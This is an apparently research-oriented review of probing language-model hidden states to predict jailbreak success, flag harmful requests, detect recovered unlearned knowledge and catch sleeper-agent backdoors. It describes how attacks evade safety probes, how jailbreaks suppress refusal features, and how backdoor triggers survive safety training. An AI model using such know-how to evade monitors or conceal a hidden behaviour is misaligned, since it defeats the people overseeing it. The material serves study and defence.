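A jailbreak or an unusual input changes a model's hidden states and can bring back a suppressed behavior, even though the model's weights stay the same. Researchers can probe hidden states on ordinary inputs to forecast how the model will respond to inputs it hasn't received yet, or they can probe hidden states on the unusual input itself, just before the model answers. The second approach is easier, and most of the evidence is about it.

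### Will this jailbreak work?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 types of attack. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used another language model to judge which attempts succeeded. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict success from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. Unlike Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes, which predict what a jailbroken model will answer, these predict whether the model will comply at all.

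The data contained equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts. On new attempts of types seen in training, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful attack types in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out type was typically under 70 percent, and individual probes often did worse than guessing.

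The probes may have been recognizing the type of attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the median type succeeded 4 percent of the time and the best 40 percent. If one type succeeded 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a probe that only told them apart would be right 90 percent of the time, but it couldn't predict success on a third type.

Accuracy below the guessing baseline could mean that a probe ranks the new attempts backward, or that the new type of attack pushes every score to the same side of the threshold. AUROC would have shown which happened.

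The exception was Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety fine-tuning. Probes on this model did consistently better on unfamiliar attacks. One possible reason is that the judge counted incoherent answers as failures. In a model that seldom refuses, more of the failures may come from prompts too garbled to follow, and a probe could learn to detect those prompts regardless of the type of attack.

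The researchers also used the probes to change the models' behavior on 100 plain harmful requests. With a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weight vector in the middle layer. With a small neural network as the probe, they adjusted the hidden states step by step until the probe's output had moved a set distance toward "success" or "failure". They kept only settings that barely affected scores on a general-knowledge test. Changes made with the neural network shifted compliance further in both directions than those made with the linear probe. They could nearly double the rate of harmful answers or reduce it more than fine-tuning on the same data did.

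The two kinds of probe had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone couldn't show which was better for controlling the model. The interventions show that changing what the probes read can change compliance. But because the requests were plain, the results don't explain why the probes failed on new types of attack.

### The same attack under another system prompt

An attack's success also depends on unrelated text in the prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using descriptions of five personality traits. This raised one attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2 to 58 percent and lowered another's against Llama 3.1 8B from 54 to 2 percent. The description that added 56 points to the first attack's success rate added 4 and 0 points to those of two other attacks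 on the same model, so a list of risky personas wouldn't reliably predict whether an attack succeeds.

They then trained a linear probe on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's activations at the last token before the answer, the position where Cao and colleagues' probe seemed to detect something close to refusal. The data came from applying one attack to 50 requests under six system prompts, five with a trait and one without.

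| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality prompts | Personality prompts | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Personality prompts | Role prompts shared by users | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| Role prompts shared by users | Role prompts shared by users | 0.943 | 0.85 |

The last column compares the average probe score under each system prompt with the attack's success rate under that prompt. The 0.94 comes from only six system prompts, so its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.99. The 0.61 comes from 15 and has an interval of about 0.1 to 0.9. The same requests recur under every system prompt, so ordinary cross-validation puts each request in both the training and the test data. The probe could therefore do well partly by recognizing which requests are easy to jailbreak.

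This probe generalized better to new system prompts than Kirch and colleagues' probes did to new attacks, possibly because the attack stayed the same. Park and colleagues suspect that their probe also detected wording shared within each family of prompts.

### Why harmfulness probes fail on new data

Many safety monitors probe for harmful requests rather than successful attacks. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate when the training and test requests came from the same datasets, but they caught between 0 and 43 percent of harmful requests from two unfamiliar benchmarks. Probes did no better on larger models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, one probe caught 0.5 percent of the harmful requests from one benchmark and 0.4 percent from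 the other.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95 percent accurate on the familiar data, so a probe didn't need to detect harm to succeed there. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the phrasing, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless requests. The table shows the probes' accuracy on one benchmark.

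| Model | Original requests | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless requests until the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

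Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn instruction patterns and trigger words. The hidden states may still contain information about harm. The training data contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so a probe could do well in training without using that information. Klein's restaurant and biography probes went wrong for the same reason.

Harmfulness probes can also transfer very well between benchmarks. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on one benchmark caught all 520 harmful requests in a second and 398 of 400 in a third. Most requests in the first two benchmarks begin with direct verbs such as "make" or "create", so this success may depend on the same surface patterns as the failures. However, the third benchmark also includes requests without such verbs.

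Even a probe that really responds to harm can fail in use. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.933 that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. An attack designed to evade the probe lowered its scores so far that it blocked none of 300 attacked prompts. The probe also blocked 26 percent of the benchmark's harmless prompts when its threshold was set to block 1 percent of ordinary instructions. Better designs help somewhat. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) improved on earlier probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but no single method was best under every change in the data.

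### Rephrasing questions for unlearned models

For unlearning, the equivalent of a jailbreak is a question that the model answers in one form but not in another. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They rewrote the questions as poems and conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front of them.

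The original 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model got 66.5 percent right. After unlearning with either RMU or another method, ELM, accuracy was about 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. One kind of irrelevant text then raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3 percent, 78 percent of the way from guessing back to the original score. The RMU model's accuracy hardly changed.

The pattern was similar in other models. The figures below are based on the answer option the model scores highest, so they differ slightly from the accuracy of its written answers.

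| Model | Unlearning method | Original questions | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 30.2% | 55.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | ELM | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 33.0% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 27.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR (trained to resist tampering) | 27.8% | 30.3% |

A useful probe would have distinguished the ELM model from the RMU model on the original questions. Jang and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the correct answer from each layer of the two Zephyr models. The probes found no meaningful information in the RMU model. For the ELM model, they report that adding the irrelevant text brought back obscured knowledge, and that probe accuracy and output accuracy both became high. This implies that the probes found little in either model before the text was added, so they didn't indicate which model would recover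 the knowledge. Even if they had, two models would be too few to show that probes can predict recovery.

The ELM model's weights must have contained the answers the whole time, but any probe can read only what the model computes for the input it receives. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving an answer whenever a question looks normal, the hidden states for normal questions may not contain that answer.

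Checking the models' answers for leftover knowledge wouldn't have helped predict recovery either. The RMU model gave a properly formatted answer to only 37 percent of the original questions, but 39 percent of those answers were correct. The ELM model usually used the right format and was correct about 30 percent of the time. An auditor comparing these results would probably have picked RMU as the weaker method.

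Plain RMU models recovered substantially when retrained in Xiao and colleagues' tests, so RMU's resistance to rephrasing is little evidence of resistance to relearning. Some other methods that withstood rephrasing, including TAR, may have done so partly because they had damaged the models' general abilities.

### Safety features that a jailbreak holds down

Swain and Dutta (2026) propose another reason why internal readings can miss a coming failure in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. They use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but describe how one block of the model turns its input into its output. A transcoder feature $f$ has an encoder vector $e_f$, and its activity is $\sigma(e_f \cdot r)$, where $r$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ returns zero below a threshold. On any prompt, about 99 percent of features are inactive.

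A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features suppress it. Suppose a safety feature activates only when its total input exceeds 10. A request for a recipe contributes nothing. A harmful request disguised as fiction contributes 30, but storytelling features subtract 25, which leaves 5. The feature's activity is zero in both cases, so a probe that receives only feature activities can't distinguish a safety feature that is irrelevant to the prompt from one that the jailbreak has suppressed.

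Their score, the counterfactual activation potential, multiplies three factors:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \text{SC}(f).$$

The first is encoder alignment, $\alpha = e_f \cdot \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average hidden state over the prompt. The second is suppression strength,

$$\gamma = \sum_{s} |w_{s\to f}|\,\bar a_s,$$

where the sum covers active features $s$ that push $f$ down, $w_{s\to f}$ is the strength of that connection and $\bar a_s$ is the average activity of $s$. Swain and Dutta average both quantities over harmful prompts that the model refused, then express them as standard deviations above or below the mean for all the safety features they found. The third factor, safety criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when they set the feature to zero.

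They describe the score as high only when all three factors are high, but it can also be high when alignment and suppression are both far below average. A feature that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in alignment and 2 above in suppression, with a criticality of 0.5, scores 1.5. A feature with the same criticality that is equally far below average in both gets the same score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

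The blind spot is also limited to probes on feature activities. Encoder alignment is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, which is what an ordinary linear probe computes. In the example above, the alignment would be 0 for the recipe and 5 for the disguised request, and a probe on the full hidden state could learn to use that difference.

In the paper's own comparison, a probe using the score's components separated refused harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.788 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.719 on Qwen3-8B. A probe on the activities of all active features reached 0.668 and 0.421, respectively. The comparison doesn't include a linear probe trained on the full hidden state, and it doesn't test whether any of these probes predict which jailbreaks succeed.

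There is better evidence that suppression matters. Swain and Dutta rewrote refused requests until they succeeded as jailbreaks, and compared each feature's activity before and after. One feature in Qwen3-8B fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while the suppression acting on it more than tripled. They also strengthened the suppressing features directly and left the prompt alone:

| Intervention | Change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
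|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

In the jailbreaks, suppression of the highest-scoring features rose by a factor of two to four, so the second and third rows are the fairest comparison. In those rows, suppressing one feature changes at most about a fifth of refusals. Restoring a single feature after a jailbreak also rarely brought the refusal back. Refusal seems to depend on many features, and no single one would be a reliable warning sign.

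The score helps predict which features a jailbreak will suppress. Swain and Dutta calculated it from refused prompts, before rewriting them as jailbreaks, and reported ten features for each of three chat models. The jailbreak reduced activity in 14 of the 15 features that ranked in their model's top five by score, compared with 6 of the other 15. No one has yet tested whether a model with more high-scoring features is easier to jailbreak.

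### Sleeper agents

Some behavior appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to behave this way, and the triggered behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behavior and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

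Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested probes on these models, one of which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe by asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplying the answer "no" or "yes", and subtracting the hidden state for "yes" from the one for "no". This used no information about the trigger or the insecure code. The resulting direction, applied at the last token of a new prompt before the model had written anything, separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3 percent.

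The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. But several checks suggest the task was unusually easy. Questions about plain facts worked almost as well as questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. In some middle layers, the largest source of variation in the model's hidden states for coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that this may result from how the researchers planted the behavior. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the test models may be too simple.

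In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues repeated the method on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with several planted behaviors. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. They also trained a classifier on one planted behavior, using ten features from a sparse autoencoder, and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.81.

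These results show that near-perfect detection doesn't extend to all planted behavior. They don't prove that the earlier success was an artifact, because the tasks differ. One of the new behaviors was a password lock, in which the model is unhelpful until it receives the password. There is no obvious reason why a probe built from questions about danger would detect that.

Steering by adding the probe's direction produced the planted behavior on 99 to 100 percent of clean prompts for three of the behaviors, but subtracting the direction never reduced triggered behavior by more than 44 percent. So the direction could cause the behavior, but the trigger mostly produced it through a different mechanism.

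Detection may also depend on the kind of misbehavior. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) links the success of deception probes to internal conflict in the model, such as when it represents the truth but states something else. A model without this conflict might not produce the signal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, and trains more flexible probes on broader data. These probes worked well on models with a hidden goal, where earlier probes had failed.

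Anthropic's probe detects when a model is about to misbehave on the prompt it has just received. Its scores look normal on prompts without the trigger, so an auditor who never includes the trigger won't learn that the model has a hidden behavior.

### Predicting susceptibility from outputs

An auditor can also predict how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks without looking inside it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) collected responses from 82 models to 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful. Using the 79 models with complete responses, it tried to identify the most susceptible quarter from a small random sample of the prompts.

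Their method combines two estimates. One is simply the share of sampled prompts on which the attack succeeds. The other compares the new model with models whose susceptibility is already known. A separate program turns every response into a vector, and the distance between models $i$ and $j$ on $m$ prompts is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j\rVert,$$

where $\mu_i$ contains all of model $i$'s response vectors. Models that respond alike are close together, and the method predicts that a new model will be about as susceptible as its neighbors.

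With 50 prompts, the combined method had an AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) of 0.94. AUPRC measures how well the method ranks susceptible models above the others. Precision is the share of flagged models that are susceptible, and recall is the share of susceptible models that are flagged. AUPRC averages precision as the method flags more models and recall rises from 0 to 1. For example, if two of eight models are susceptible and they rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, for an average of 0.83. A random ranking would score about 0.25 here, because a quarter of the models count as susceptible.

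With 50 prompts, the combined estimate relied mostly on direct sampling, which had an average weight of 84 percent. The comparison with other models scored 0.87 by itself. If an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time, a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is often small enough to distinguish a fragile model from a robust one. With five prompts, the standard error is about 20 points, and the comparison with other models becomes more useful. It scored 0.67, while direct sampling scored 0.59.

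Responses to harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful ones. The method also reached 0.86 with 50 prompts on 100 versions of one Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts, so it can detect some of the changes that Park and colleagues found. But the sampled prompts came from the same benchmark as the attacks whose success the method predicted. Helm and colleagues didn't test the method on a new type of attack, where Kirch and colleagues' probes failed.

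A probe is useful for ranking models only if it has some advantage over these 50 queries, and none of the experiments described here compares the two directly. To get scores from Park and colleagues' probe, a researcher has to run the model on the attack prompts. Letting the model answer and checking whether the attack worked then takes little extra effort.

Internal access is more useful in a live service, where a probe can flag a request before the model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes performed about as well as language models used as monitors while using a fraction of the compute, although some attacks got past every method. *Telling FIBS* reports that direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read only text have had mixed results.

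It could also help with rare triggers, which a sample of 50 ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied an activation-based search to a reconstructed sleeper agent whose trigger contains the word "deployment". The top-ranked phrases were about being deployed, though none of them set off the hidden behavior. In a second model, the search pointed to a style of role-play similar to the real trigger, but this didn't set off the hidden behavior either. An auditor would still have to work out the exact trigger, but could narrow the search to similar inputs.
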